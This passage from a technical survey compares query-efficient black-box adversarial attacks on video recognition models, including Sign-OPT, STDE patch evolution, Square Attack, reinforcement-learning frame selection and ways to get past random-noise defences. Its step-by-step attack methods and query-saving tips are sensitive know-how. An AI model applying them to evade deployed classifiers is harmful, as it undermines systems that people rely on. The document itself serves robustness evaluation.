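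Opt-attack searches for the distance to the decision boundary along a given direction. Suppose the boundary was 10 units away along the previous direction and is 10.234 units away along a slightly different one. Opt-attack first queries the video at distance 10, gets the original label, and moves outwards by 1% at a time. It still gets the original label at 10.1 and 10.201 but a different label at 10.303, so the boundary lies between 10 and 10.303. Each further query tests the midpoint and halves the interval. Nine more queries, for a total of 13, narrow it to less than 0.001.

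The search needs this precision because the attack divides the difference between two nearly equal distances by a small number (0.005), which magnifies any error in them. Opt-attack averages 20 random directions per gradient estimate. At 13 queries per direction, each estimate takes 260 queries, and the search for a good step size adds more. On ImageNet, Opt-attack took 71,100 queries to reduce the average L2 length of the perturbation to 6.98, and 237,342 to reduce it to 3.11. A white-box attack reached 1.94.

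### One query instead of thirteen

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that one query shows whether a new direction is better, though not by how much. The tester goes the old distance along the new direction and checks the label:

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\epsilon u)-g(\theta)\big)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the label is still } y\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

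Here $\epsilon$ is a small step, not the perturbation budget. In the example, the query at distance 10 returns the original label, so the boundary is further away and the sign is +1. The attack multiplies each random direction by its sign, averages 200 of these products, and moves $\theta$ in the direction opposite to the average. It needs the longer search only to measure the distance after each step and to set the step size.

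Discarding the size of each change makes the estimate less accurate. If the changes follow a bell curve, the cosine is multiplied by the same 0.8 as when an attack keeps only the signs of a noisy gradient, so the tester needs about 1.6 times as many directions. Each direction takes 1 query instead of 13, so the total number of queries still falls about eightfold. This is consistent with the results of Cheng, Singh and colleagues, who report that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. After 30,000 queries on ImageNet, Sign-OPT's average L2 length was 2.99, compared with 16.77 for Opt-attack.

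The convergence bound for this search includes a term proportional to $d/\sqrt{Q}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $Q$ is the number of directions per step, and taking more steps does not reduce this term. With 200 directions and the hundreds of thousands of pixel values in a video, the bound guarantees very little. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to make the search converge faster.

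### Starting from another video

A direction for 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels has 602,112 entries. By the earlier rule, 200 signs give a cosine of about 0.015, which is half the value for an ImageNet image. A good starting direction therefore matters more for video than for images.

The attack in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difference between the original video and one from another class. Moving along this direction fades one video into the other, with an even blend halfway. Like a blend of two still images, this contains two objects, but it also contains two movements, which may happen at different times and in different parts of the frame. The second video's edges keep following their own paths, and the attack then has to use very noisy estimates to remove whatever the wrong label doesn't depend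 on.

For an untargeted attack on images, Sign-OPT can start from random noise. A classifier will rarely assign noise to one chosen class, so a targeted attack normally starts from an example of that class. Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, try 100 other videos and keep the one with the nearest boundary. Measuring all 100 distances could take around 1,000 queries. A tester can avoid most of these queries by first testing each candidate at the shortest distance found so far and dropping it if the attack fails there. Shifting a video in time would then provide more candidates for about one query each.

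Wang and colleagues also compared Opt-attack with Sign-OPT on 16-frame clips. They attacked a 3D ResNeXt, which they label C3D, and LRCN, an image network followed by an LSTM. An attack stopped when the mean absolute perturbation per pixel fell to 3 (untargeted) or 9 (targeted) on the 0-to-255 scale, or after 1,000 steps. Each cell gives the average number of queries and the final mean perturbation.

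| Target and dataset | Opt-attack, untargeted | Sign-OPT, untargeted | Opt-attack, targeted | Sign-OPT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 54,314 (3.88) | 13,306 (2.91) | 124,768 (12.70) | 31,640 (8.95) |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,012 (2.85) | 4,945 (2.43) | 214,719 (18.28) | 32,485 (8.92) |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 21,328 (3.47) | 4,274 (2.81) | 43,975 (12.18) | 24,370 (8.73) |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 24,857 (2.86) | 4,458 (2.57) | 40,073 (10.94) | 24,064 (8.74) |

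Sign-OPT needed 1.7 to 6.6 times fewer queries than Opt-attack. The real advantage is larger, because Opt-attack's targeted perturbations still exceeded the limit on average when it stopped. Other groups also found that targeted Opt-attack needs many queries. Wei and colleagues report medians of 205,287 to 445,279, and *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists more than 60,000 for every combination of model and dataset. All three papers propose attacks that perturb only selected frames.

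(The equation for the sign in the paper by Wang and colleagues has the two cases reversed, which would make the distance longer. Anyone reimplementing the attack should use the Sign-OPT version.)

### Evolving patches instead of following a gradient

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE), an attack that uses no gradient. STDE covers parts of the original video with rectangles from a second video. It searches only for the rectangles' corners and the frames that receive one. A 16-frame clip requires four coordinates and one on-off switch per frame, or 80 numbers in total.

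1. Draw random rectangles and frames until there are 15 candidates that all produce a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the target label.
2. Take the best candidate and two others at random. Add the difference between the two others' coordinates to those of the best. Keep a frame only if the best candidate and at least one of the two others use it.
3. Shift the coordinates randomly by −1, 0 or 1, and switch one random frame on or off (two in a targeted attack).
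4. Query the resulting video. If the attack fails, reject the candidate. Otherwise, rate it by the area covered, with a bonus for rectangles that overlap between frames.
5. If the new candidate is better than the worst of the 15, replace the worst. Return to step 2.

If the best candidate's rectangle has its left edge at column 40 and the other two have theirs at 52 and 47, the new edge is at column 40 + (52 − 47) = 45. Smaller differences between the other two therefore lead to smaller moves. The printed algorithm queries every new candidate, but the tester can calculate each one's area first and skip any that would rank below the worst one even with the right label.

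The attacked models were C3D, TPN and the non-local network (NL), with one test video per class. Clips had 16 frames, except for NL on Kinetics-400, where they had 32. Untargeted attacks were limited to 10,000 queries and targeted attacks to 50,000. STDE succeeded on every video, so each cell gives only the average share of the video covered and the average number of queries.

| Target and dataset | Untargeted | Targeted |
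|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.06% (2,600) | 18.70% (2,700) |
| NL, UCF-101 | 0.70% (2,620) | 9.33% (2,820) |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.64% (2,730) | 9.41% (2,850) |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.06% (1,800) | 26.10% (8,310) |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 1.03% (2,783) | 7.02% (3,751) |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.14% (2,798) | 20.00% (3,677) |

As with Opt-attack, success is almost guaranteed, because the search keeps only successful candidates and a patch that covers everything is the same as the second video. The UCF-101 query counts are nearly the same for targeted and untargeted attacks, so they probably reflect when the search stopped improving more than how hard the attack was. The extra difficulty of targeted attacks shows in the patch area, which was 2.6 to 13 times as large as in untargeted attacks.

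### What a patch result measures

A patch attack can change pixel values by any amount within a small area, yet its total change can be similar to that of an attack that makes small, capped changes everywhere. For the patch attack STDE, Jiang, Chen and colleagues report a mean squared error of 120.2 in untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101. If they averaged over the whole clip, the typical change is about 11 steps out of 255, compared with about 13 for most values under a pixel-capped attack with a budget of 0.05. STDE concentrates the change in 4% of the video, where the typical change is about 54 steps and a viewer can see it.

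A visible patch also makes it less clear that the classifier is wrong. When a quarter of a video shows billiards and the rest shows surfing, "billiards" is arguably a reasonable answer. A targeted STDE result therefore partly measures which of two visible actions the classifier outputs. Untargeted results with small patches are better evidence of a weakness, especially because the pasted content may not matter much in those attacks. In a variant that used small floating boxes instead of rectangles, plain white boxes fooled C3D on 65.3% of UCF-101 videos, while boxes filled with content from another video fooled it on 60.4%.

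Jiang, Chen and colleagues also compared STDE with Patch-RS, which places patches by random search. When the two methods covered similar areas, Patch-RS succeeded on 27% to 64% of videos in untargeted attacks and on at most 7% in targeted ones. But Patch-RS normally uses scores to decide which changes to keep, and in this test it received only labels, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well random search works with scores.

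BSCA, an attack that overlays floating comments on the video, was tested both with scores and with only the predicted label. The label was enough for most of its successes, but losing the scores lowered its success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points in five of six untargeted tests and raised it by 3 in the other.

### Random search with scores

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the main gradient-free alternative when scores are available and the budget limits the change to each pixel value. It starts by adding one-pixel-wide vertical stripes to the image, with each colour channel raised or lowered by the full budget. Each step then picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to the highest or lowest allowed value, and makes one query. The attack keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the true class's score and the runner-up's. The squares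 start at 5% of the image and shrink as the attack continues.

With a perturbation budget of 0.05 on ImageNet, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. Bandits, the running-estimate attack with tiles, averaged 957, 727 and 394 on the same models. These averages leave out failed attacks, but Square Attack also failed less often. Its median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

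Much of the saving in queries comes from using squares. On ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares of constant colour, compared with 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs. The scattered version still needed fewer queries than Bandits, perhaps because each of its queries tries a full-strength perturbation that could end the attack, whereas Bandits uses many queries only to estimate gradients.

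A larger input shouldn't make random search much less efficient under a pixel cap. Suppose the gradient has no spatial pattern and the tester changes $N$ equal blocks of the clip, one per query, keeping the changes that help. To first order, the loss falls by about $0.56\,\epsilon\sqrt{N}\,\|g\|_2$, where $\epsilon$ is again the perturbation budget. One NES step that uses the same $N$ queries as antithetic pairs lowers it by exactly as much, and neither result depends on the number of pixel values. (This is a calculation, not a published result.)

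On video, the square becomes a block that also extends over time, like the tiles in Cube-Evo (Zhan and colleagues), and the tester has to choose how many frames it covers. In a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112, a block containing 5% of the values could be 25 pixels wide and high through all 16 frames, or 50 pixels wide and high through four. The 16-frame block suits a classifier that averages over frames, such as TSN, while the four-frame block is safer against 3D networks, where gradients in different frames can oppose one another.

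No published study seems to report results for both Square Attack and a gradient-estimating attack on the same video classifiers. Plinskiy and colleagues come closest, because they include both Square Attack and GEO-TRAP's gradient estimation in VCR-Bench, with a standard setting of 200 iterations for black-box attacks. Their paper gives no separate results for either, but anyone can now use VCR-Bench to compare them. The comparison should count queries instead of iterations, because GEO-TRAP uses at least two queries per iteration and Square Attack uses one.

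### Choosing by access and budget

If the attacker can see scores, has a few hundred queries and must limit how much each pixel changes, Square Attack is probably the best first choice for an untargeted test, although the evidence for it comes from images. With thousands of queries, or for a targeted attack, GEO-TRAP has stronger evidence on video. If the classifier returns only the top class's score, V-BAD is the better-tested option.

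With fewer than about 1,000 queries, Sign-OPT can take only a few steps, so a surrogate is more useful, as in the attack by Gupta and colleagues. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) uses a surrogate to guide a label-only search and reports about five times the success rate of earlier attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. Sign-OPT becomes practical for untargeted attacks above a few thousand queries, but targeted attacks take tens of thousands. STDE needs far fewer queries for targeted attacks, but it is an option only if the test allows visible patches.

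Sign-OPT is also worth running when scores are available, as a check on score-based attacks. Its untargeted attacks on video took 4,274 to 13,306 queries on average, in the same range as many score-based attacks. They ended with a mean change of about 3 steps out of 255, while pixel-capped attacks usually change most values by 8 to 13. These figures don't show that Sign-OPT is the better attack, because the classifiers differ and Sign-OPT doesn't limit the change to any single pixel. But if it reaches the same pixel cap in fewer queries than a score-based attack on the same classifier, the score-based attack is using the scores inefficiently and its query count overstates the classifier's robustness.

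## Perturbing only selected frames and regions

A sparse attack changes only some frames of a video, or only some regions within them. Papers on sparse attacks usually claim that the altered video stays closer to the original and that searching over fewer pixel values takes fewer queries. The first claim is easy to show, but the second depends on how the test limits the perturbation.

Suppose an attack with a cap of $\epsilon$ per pixel value draws its noise and takes its step only within a set $S$ of values. By the earlier budget argument, one signed step with $n$ antithetic pairs changes the loss by about

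$$\Delta L\approx-\,0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|g_S\|_2$$

where $g_S$ is the part of the gradient inside $S$. Its norm can't exceed that of the full gradient, so selecting frames never makes a single step more effective. The estimated signs become more accurate inside $S$, but fewer values move.

If 4 of 16 frames hold half of the gradient's squared length, a step on those four frames has 71% of the effect of a step on all 16, and the attack needs twice as many pairs to make up the difference. Under an L2 budget, perturbing only those four frames halves the number of pairs, because they hold twice their proportional share of the squared length and can use the whole budget.

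### Ranking frames and masking regions

The heuristic attack by Wei and colleagues is a version of Opt-attack that sets parts of the starting direction, the difference between two videos, to zero. It does so in three operations:

1. Restore one frame to its clean version, submit the video, and record the probability of the wrong label. Repeat for every frame. A frame matters little if the wrong label keeps a high probability without it.
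2. Restore the frames cumulatively, least important first. Keep a restoration if the label stays wrong and the mean change at the boundary stays below a limit (3 on the 0-to-255 scale for untargeted attacks, 30 for targeted ones).
3. Within the frames, perturb only the most salient regions, those likely to catch a viewer's eye. An image-processing routine finds them without queries. The regions cover 60% of each frame in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones.

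The attack then searches for a shorter distance as Opt-attack does, using only labels, but ranking the frames also requires the top class's probability. Each cell below gives the median number of queries and the final mean absolute change per pixel over the whole video.

| Target, dataset and goal | Opt-attack | Frame selection only | Frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101, untargeted | 17,998 (4.25) | 16,292 (4.09) | 12,940 (3.03) |
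| LRCN, UCF-101, untargeted | 12,360 (1.83) | 14,714 (1.88) | 8,422 (1.84) |
| LRCN, HMDB-51, untargeted | 18,655 (2.76) | 15,370 (2.80) | 13,312 (1.54) |
| C3D, UCF-101, targeted | 207,945 (9.09) | 313,229 (7.81) | 167,217 (10.86) |
| LRCN, UCF-101, targeted | 445,279 (13.48) | 566,719 (11.79) | 399,655 (11.21) |
| LRCN, HMDB-51, targeted | 224,414 (3.86) | 339,367 (4.06) | 206,120 (12.80) |

In untargeted attacks, the full method used 28% to 32% fewer queries than Opt-attack, with a mean perturbation that was about the same size or smaller. This saving is plausibly real, because Opt-attack minimises the perturbation's overall length and doesn't cap the change to each pixel.

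Most of the reduction in queries came from selecting regions, which takes no queries. Frame selection alone raised the median query count in four of the six rows, by as much as 51%. Wei and colleagues found that the frame search took about 12% of the queries in untargeted attacks and 39.75% in targeted ones. Without that share, the targeted medians are 9% to 23% lower than Opt-attack's, so the selected frames probably shortened the later search a little, but finding them took more queries than they saved.

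The full method's query savings in targeted attacks are less convincing because the attacks stopped at different perturbation sizes. For LRCN on HMDB-51, the method used 8% fewer queries but ended with more than three times the mean change. Wei and colleagues suggest that sparse starting directions can trap the search in a local optimum, which ends it early. When Wang and colleagues set a common stopping point for the mean change, the heuristic attack needed more queries than plain Opt-attack in seven of eight tests. The final mean changes still differed because some attacks reached the step limit before the stopping point and others overshot it, and the heuristic attack's was smaller in all eight tests.

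### When the estimated gradient becomes zero

Li and colleagues compared the heuristic attack with GEO-TRAP and found that the heuristic attack's estimated gradient became zero after some steps. The attack then stopped making queries, and its success rate was low. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, it averaged 26,741 queries and succeeded on 29.0% of videos, while GEO-TRAP averaged 71,820 queries and succeeded on 85.8%.

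A likely cause is the limited precision of the distance search. If the search can't detect any of the small differences in distance to the boundary, the whole estimate is zero. When an estimate doesn't help, the heuristic attack makes its test changes ten times smaller, which makes the differences even harder to detect.

Stopping early lowers an attack's average query count even when the attack fails. Dividing that average by the success rate gives the number of queries per success, which was about 92,000 for the heuristic attack and 84,000 for GEO-TRAP. For targeted attacks on TPN with Jester, the heuristic attack used fewer queries per success than GEO-TRAP (27,000 versus 45,000), but it succeeded on fewer than half of the videos.

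Li and colleagues also set no perturbation budget for the heuristic attack, because its changes are sparse. In untargeted attacks on C3D with Jester, the heuristic attack's worst frame had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.06 dB, compared with 28.30 dB for GEO-TRAP. These ratios correspond to typical pixel changes of about 20 and 10, respectively, on the 0–255 scale.

The failures are puzzling because Opt-attack keeps the video mislabelled throughout its search. Wei and colleagues report 100% success in their main comparison. Li and colleagues may have applied a stricter test of success or changed how the attack starts.

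### Learning which frames to attack

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward for its choices and making well-rewarded choices more likely. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* used it to select frames in 2020. The agent is a recurrent network that takes image features from all the frames and outputs a probability of selecting each one. The attack then runs NES on the selected frames, using 48 queries per gradient estimate and starting from an image model's gradients, as V-BAD does.

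The agent's reward has three parts. Two depend on the video alone and are higher when the selected frames differ from one another and represent the rest of the video well. The third depends on the finished attack and is higher when the mean perturbation is small. The reward drops by only 0.1% if the attack takes more than 15,000 queries and becomes −1 above 30,000, so the number of queries has little effect below that limit.

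A second version replaces the third part with a target for the number of frames, so its agent can learn without querying the classifier. These are the average queries and success rates for untargeted attacks:

| Target and dataset | Opt-attack | Heuristic attack | Agent without feedback | Agent with attack feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 15,076 (74%) | 13,610 (79%) | 8,368 (83%) | 9,402 (86%) |
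| LRCN, UCF-101 | 9,033 (57%) | 9,460 (49%) | 4,132 (68%) | 6,132 (63%) |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 13,274 (76%) | 11,871 (78%) | 10,728 (94%) | 24,949 (98%) |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,207 (62%) | 15,663 (66%) | 10,892 (68%) | 18,868 (64%) |

Feedback from the classifier raised the number of queries in all four tests, and on HMDB-51 the agent with feedback needed more queries than Opt-attack. The agent without feedback needed fewer queries than Opt-attack, but this may have little to do with its choice of frames, because both agents direct an attack that uses scores and an image model, while Opt-attack uses only labels.

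The paper's ablation removes the agent and keeps the estimator fixed, but it doesn't report query counts. Selection reduced the mean change from 6.50 to 1.86 on the 0-to-255 scale and left 74.65% of frames untouched. The lower mean comes entirely from counting the untouched frames as zeros, since dividing 1.86 by the remaining quarter gives a mean change of about 7.3 within the attacked frames, slightly more than without selection.

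In another test in the same paper, attacks under a pixel cap succeeded less often when they perturbed fewer frames. The second version attacked C3D on ten UCF-101 videos with a cap of 0.05. Targeted attacks always succeeded when the agent selected about 80% of the frames, but the success rate fell to 60% with 70% of the frames, 40% with half and zero with 30%. Untargeted attacks succeeded on every video with half of the frames and on 60% of the videos with 30% of the frames. Ten videos is a small sample, but the direction of the effect matches the first-order calculation.

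### Deleting frames one at a time

The agent in Wang and colleagues (2021) starts with a perturbation equal to the difference between the clean video and another video, masked to salient regions. It repeatedly chooses a frame and removes the perturbation from it. During initial training, the agent earns 1 if the label stays wrong, 0 if the removal makes the attack fail, and −1 if it chooses a frame it has already cleared. The process ends at the first choice that doesn't earn 1. For a targeted attack, the agent then trains further on the video being attacked, and the reward for a successful removal is the target class's probability. Sign-OPT refines the remaining perturbation.

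This design allows the fairest published comparison between sparse and dense search, because plain Sign-OPT uses the same estimator and stopping rule. Selecting frames and regions cut queries by 34% to 69% across eight tests. The largest reduction was from 13,306 to 4,173 queries, in untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101.

However, the stopping rule favours sparse perturbations because it uses the mean change over the whole video, counting untouched pixels as zeros. In the test with the largest saving, the final mean was 2.43 with 69.63% of the values untouched, so the changed values moved by about 8 steps on average. Sign-OPT alone ended with a mean of 2.91 spread over the whole video. If the changes are similarly distributed in both cases, the sparse perturbation was about 1.5 times as long in L2 terms, so the attack could stop without shrinking it as far. Rerunning both attacks and stopping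 them at the same L2 length would show how much of the saving remains.

The counts also exclude the agent's initial training, which took 17,600 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,052 for targeted ones. At the reported savings over Sign-OPT, it takes 2 to 11 videos to save as many queries as the training used, which is reasonable for a large test. Even after training, only about 60% of the queries in untargeted attacks were used for the attack itself, and the rest were used to run the agent's selection.

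### Two agents inside the attack loop

*Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan) introduced AstFocus, which uses two agents to choose frames and regions again at every attack step. One agent decides whether to include each frame, and the other picks one 65 × 65 pixel patch in every frame from a grid of overlapping candidates. The attack then uses NES with 60 samples to estimate the gradient only inside the chosen patches of the chosen frames, and takes a projected-gradient step there.

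Both agents share a reward based on the gap between the true class and its strongest rival. For an untargeted attack, let

$$V=\exp\big(P(\text{runner-up})-P(\text{true class})\big)$$

The shared reward is the relative increase in $V$ after a step. If the top class's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.65 and the runner-up's rises from 0.20 to 0.25, $V$ rises from 0.607 to 0.670, which gives a reward of 0.105. In a targeted attack, the target class replaces the runner-up. The paper assumes that the classifier returns only the top class's score, but computing this reward requires the scores of two classes.

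The patch agent also earns a reward for choosing patches whose edges suggest that they contain an object. The frame agent earns separate rewards for choosing representative frames and for keeping the number of frames close to ten. Both agents update their choices after every unsuccessful step, whereas the 2020 agent updated only after a whole attack had finished.

An ablation on C3D with 20 HMDB-51 videos tests the two agents separately. In the last row, random choices of frames and patches replace both agents.

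| Selection | Average queries | Success rate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense NES attack) | 3,662 | 73.3% | 6.37 |
| Regions only | 2,670 | 88.3% | 4.21 |
| Frames only | 2,757 | 93.3% | 4.53 |
| Frames and regions | 2,227 | 100% | 3.35 |
| Random frames and regions | 2,632 | 86.7% | 3.62 |

Selecting only frames or only regions saved about a quarter of the queries, and selecting both saved 39%. But random selection achieved 72% of that 39% saving, so most of it doesn't depend on knowing which parts of the video matter. The agents also have little time to learn, because the algorithm as printed starts them from scratch for every video, and 2,227 queries at 60 per estimate allow only about 37 steps.

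The query counts in the ablation have an accounting problem. The paper says that it includes failed videos and sets a limit of 15,000 queries for untargeted attacks. In the dense row, failures at that limit would add 4,005 queries to the average by themselves, more than the 3,662 reported. The ablation may have used a lower limit, or some failed attacks may have stopped early. (The success rates also fit three runs on 20 videos better than the five runs that the paper describes.)

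### Why random patches could save queries

To first order, a step on a random patch should achieve less than a step on the whole clip. On frames of 112 × 112 pixels, the patches cover about a third of each frame, so perturbing them in ten of 16 frames changes 21% of the clip's values. A step on a random selection of that size has about 46% of the effect of a step on the whole clip. The reduction in queries must therefore come from something that the first-order calculation for a single step omits.

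One candidate is how steps combine. Suppose the clip consists of $K$ blocks with equal shares of the gradient's squared length, and the attack moves a different block by the full budget at each step. Each step lowers the loss by $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2/\sqrt{K}$, so $K$ steps lower it by

$$0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{K n}\,\|g\|_2$$

If a dense attack takes steps as large as the budget and discards earlier estimates, each step replaces the previous signs with equally noisy ones, so the attack has about the same effect as a single step. With 16 blocks, the block-by-block attack is about four times as effective, but it is no better than a dense attack that pools the same $Kn$ pairs before choosing its signs. Taking smaller steps in the dense attack would also narrow the gap.

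If this explains the result, selection compensates for a weak dense baseline, and a dense attack with a running gradient estimate should achieve much of the same reduction in queries. The paper tested the running estimate of Ilyas and colleagues only within AstFocus, where it made little difference.

Curvature is another possible explanation. When a step's signs are nearly random, the effect of curvature adds up over the pixel values that change, and a patch contains fewer of them. Perturbing only patches could therefore reduce the harm from a poor gradient estimate in AstFocus, even if the patches were random.

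Another result supports the view that leaving frames out increases the number of queries needed under a pixel cap. As the number of frames that AstFocus aims to select increased, queries slowly fell and the success rate settled at 100%, but the mean change rose considerably. The researchers chose ten frames as a compromise. A tester who cares only about queries under a pixel cap should therefore try more frames.

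In the paper's main comparison, AstFocus had the lowest average query count in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and goal, with 7% to 65% fewer queries than the next-best attack. The method works well as a whole, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sparsity because the other attacks use different estimators and starting points.

### Fixed distortions on small patches

*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramesh Babu and colleagues, keeps the two agents but drops the gradient estimator. One agent selects frames, and the other picks a large cell from a grid, then a small patch inside that cell. The attack adds a distortion of fixed strength (Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise or "dead pixels") to the patch and queries the classifier, repeating the process until the label changes. It then removes the least useful distortions one by one as long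 as the label stays wrong.

The rewards resemble those of AstFocus, except that the second stage favours patches with strong motion. The targets include the temporal shift module (TSM), an image network that exchanges some features between neighbouring frames. Each cell gives the average queries, the success rate and the mean change on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Target and dataset | Blur | Noise | Dead pixels |
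|---|---|---|---|
| TSM, HMDB-51 | 921; 83%; 0.84 | 802; 88%; 1.02 | 600; 90%; 1.82 |
| TSM, UCF-101 | 863; 85%; 0.74 | 865; 84%; 1.47 | 306; 94%; 2.49 |
| TSN, HMDB-51 | 433; 96%; 0.68 | 948; 94%; 1.99 | 238; 98%; 2.37 |
| TSN, UCF-101 | 3,243; 91%; 0.68 | 886; 94%; 1.38 | 373; 96%; 2.42 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 8,710; 95%; 0.84 | 320; 100%; 1.02 | 378; 99%; 1.82 |
| C3D, UCF-101 | 1,783; 90%; 2.26 | 2,829; 96%; 5.66 | 2,602; 81%; 6.35 |
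| SlowFast, HMDB-51 | 1,103; 78%; 0.65 | 359; 97%; 1.73 | 203; 99%; 2.09 |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 935; 89%; 0.70 | 852; 86%; 2.40 | 419; 94%; 1.66 |

(The mean changes for C3D on HMDB-51 exactly match those for TSM, which looks like a copying error.)

These query counts can't include each failed video at 10,000 queries, the paper's limit. With blur against TSM on HMDB-51, the attack fails on 17% of videos, which alone would contribute 1,700 queries to the average, but the reported average is 921. The figures for the rival attacks in the same comparison are identical to those in the AstFocus paper, whose stated protocol counts failed videos and allows 15,000 queries. If the dead-pixel counts cover only successes, adding each failure at 10,000 queries shrinks their margin over AstFocus but still leaves them lower in seven of the eight rows.

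Factors other than sparsity could explain the remaining advantage. Every query tests a full-strength change that could end the attack, as in Square Attack, and there is no cap on how much each pixel can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with the reported variance of 0.005 typically changes a value by about 18 levels on a 0–255 scale, which is more than the usual caps allow. The agents also train on other videos first, and the reported averages cover only test videos. The omitted training queries could number hundreds of thousands if each UCF-101 training video took even 100.

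Ramesh Babu and colleagues also compared patches of 13 × 13 and 5 × 5 pixels. The smaller patches gave a smaller mean change in all eight tests but needed fewer queries in only four. They conclude that larger patches save queries, but their results are evenly split. In a separate ablation, using the region and frame agents together took 110 queries, compared with 136 for the region agent alone and 149 for the frame agent alone.

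### What one-frame attacks add

Attacks with full access to the model show that some frames can influence a classifier's output much more than others. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang and colleagues perturbed only the most vulnerable frame of each Kinetics-400 clip. With each pixel change capped at 4/255, the attack fooled I3D on 95% of videos, SlowFast on 90% and ir-CSN on 79%. With a cap of 16/255, the rates were between 97% and 100%.

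*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports similar results for I3D on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, with success rates of 99.5% to 100% from perturbing one frame. The attack shifts parts of the picture and adds noise. It chooses frames by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. It limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of a cap on pixel changes.

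Neither result means that a query attack could succeed on one frame with few queries. To first order, a tester who has the model's weights can move every value in the right direction, while a tester who estimates the gradient from 48 antithetic pairs gets only slightly more than half of the signs right. For a 224 × 224 frame whose gradient values are normally distributed, the step computed from the weights is about 56 times as effective as the estimated one.

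The one-frame results suggest a way to find important frames with fewer queries. Hwang and colleagues identified the most vulnerable positions by adding random noise to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough. On 32-frame clips, this takes 3,200 queries, plus 100 for the clean clips if the tester hasn't already classified them. In I3D and SlowFast, the network's structure determines which positions are vulnerable, so the same measurement can be used for a whole test set as long as the sampling stays fixed. The heuristic attack, by contrast, repeats its frame search for every video.

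Knowing these positions helps most under an L2 budget or when searching for the nearest decision boundary. If 8 of 32 frames held nearly all of the gradient, restricting the noise to them would cut the required queries to about a quarter in the first-order calculation. Under a per-pixel cap, the same restriction would leave the query count unchanged, but the other 24 frames would stay unperturbed.

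## Testing a defended or randomised classifier

A low success rate against a defended classifier can mean that few small changes fool it. It can also mean that the defence has distorted the score differences the attack uses to estimate its gradient. In that case, small changes that fool the classifier still exist, and an attack with better measurements can find them.

### Noise in the difference between two queries

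If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, a probe that changes the true class's probability by 0.001 changes the reported score for only about one video in ten. Repeating the queries returns the same scores, so the tester needs a larger probe. If the service hides its scores, the tester should switch to a label-only attack, since hiding the scores doesn't change the decision boundary.

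Other defences resize the frames at random, shuffle them or add noise, with a fresh draw for every query, so they disturb the estimate in the same way as random clip sampling. Again let $s$ be the standard deviation of the loss between draws, and $\Delta$ the typical difference that the probe itself makes. Averaging $m$ submissions of each video reduces the noise variance in the measured difference from $2s^2$ to $2s^2/m$. To bring the noise down to a share $q$ of the probe's effect, the tester therefore needs

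$$m=\frac{2s^2}{q^2\Delta^2}$$

submissions of each video.

If a defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$ to every pixel value, the noise typically changes the loss by $\nu\|g\|_2$ to first order, and a pair with probe size $\sigma$ changes it by $2\sigma\|g\|_2$. The gradient cancels from the ratio, so $s/\Delta=\nu/(2\sigma)$ for both clips and images. With $\nu$ = 0.02 and $\sigma$ = 0.001, the ratio is 10. Reducing the noise to half of the probe's effect then takes 800 submissions of each video in the pair, or 1,600 queries per search direction. With $\sigma$ = 0.01, it takes 16 queries.

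Repeating queries is usually a poor use of them, however, because NES already averages over its search directions. If the tester can afford $N$ pairs in total and submits each one $m$ times, the squared cosine with the true gradient is about

$$\frac{N}{d\,\big(m+2s^2/\Delta^2\big)}$$

which is highest at $m=1$. With the smaller probe, 800 repeats give only a fifth of the squared cosine that the same queries would give on fresh directions. With the larger probe and no repeats, the tester needs just three times as many pairs as without the defence.

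*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence on images, with the same noise level and the smaller probe. NES failed on 76.2% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries. With ten repeats, it failed on 78.1% under the same limit and 69.1% when allowed 100,000 queries. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, repeats helped NES slightly even under the fixed limit, which the calculation doesn't predict.

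Repeats helped Square Attack much more, cutting its failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1% under the fixed limit. The attack keeps or discards each change after a single comparison, so one unlucky draw can make it keep a change that sets it back.

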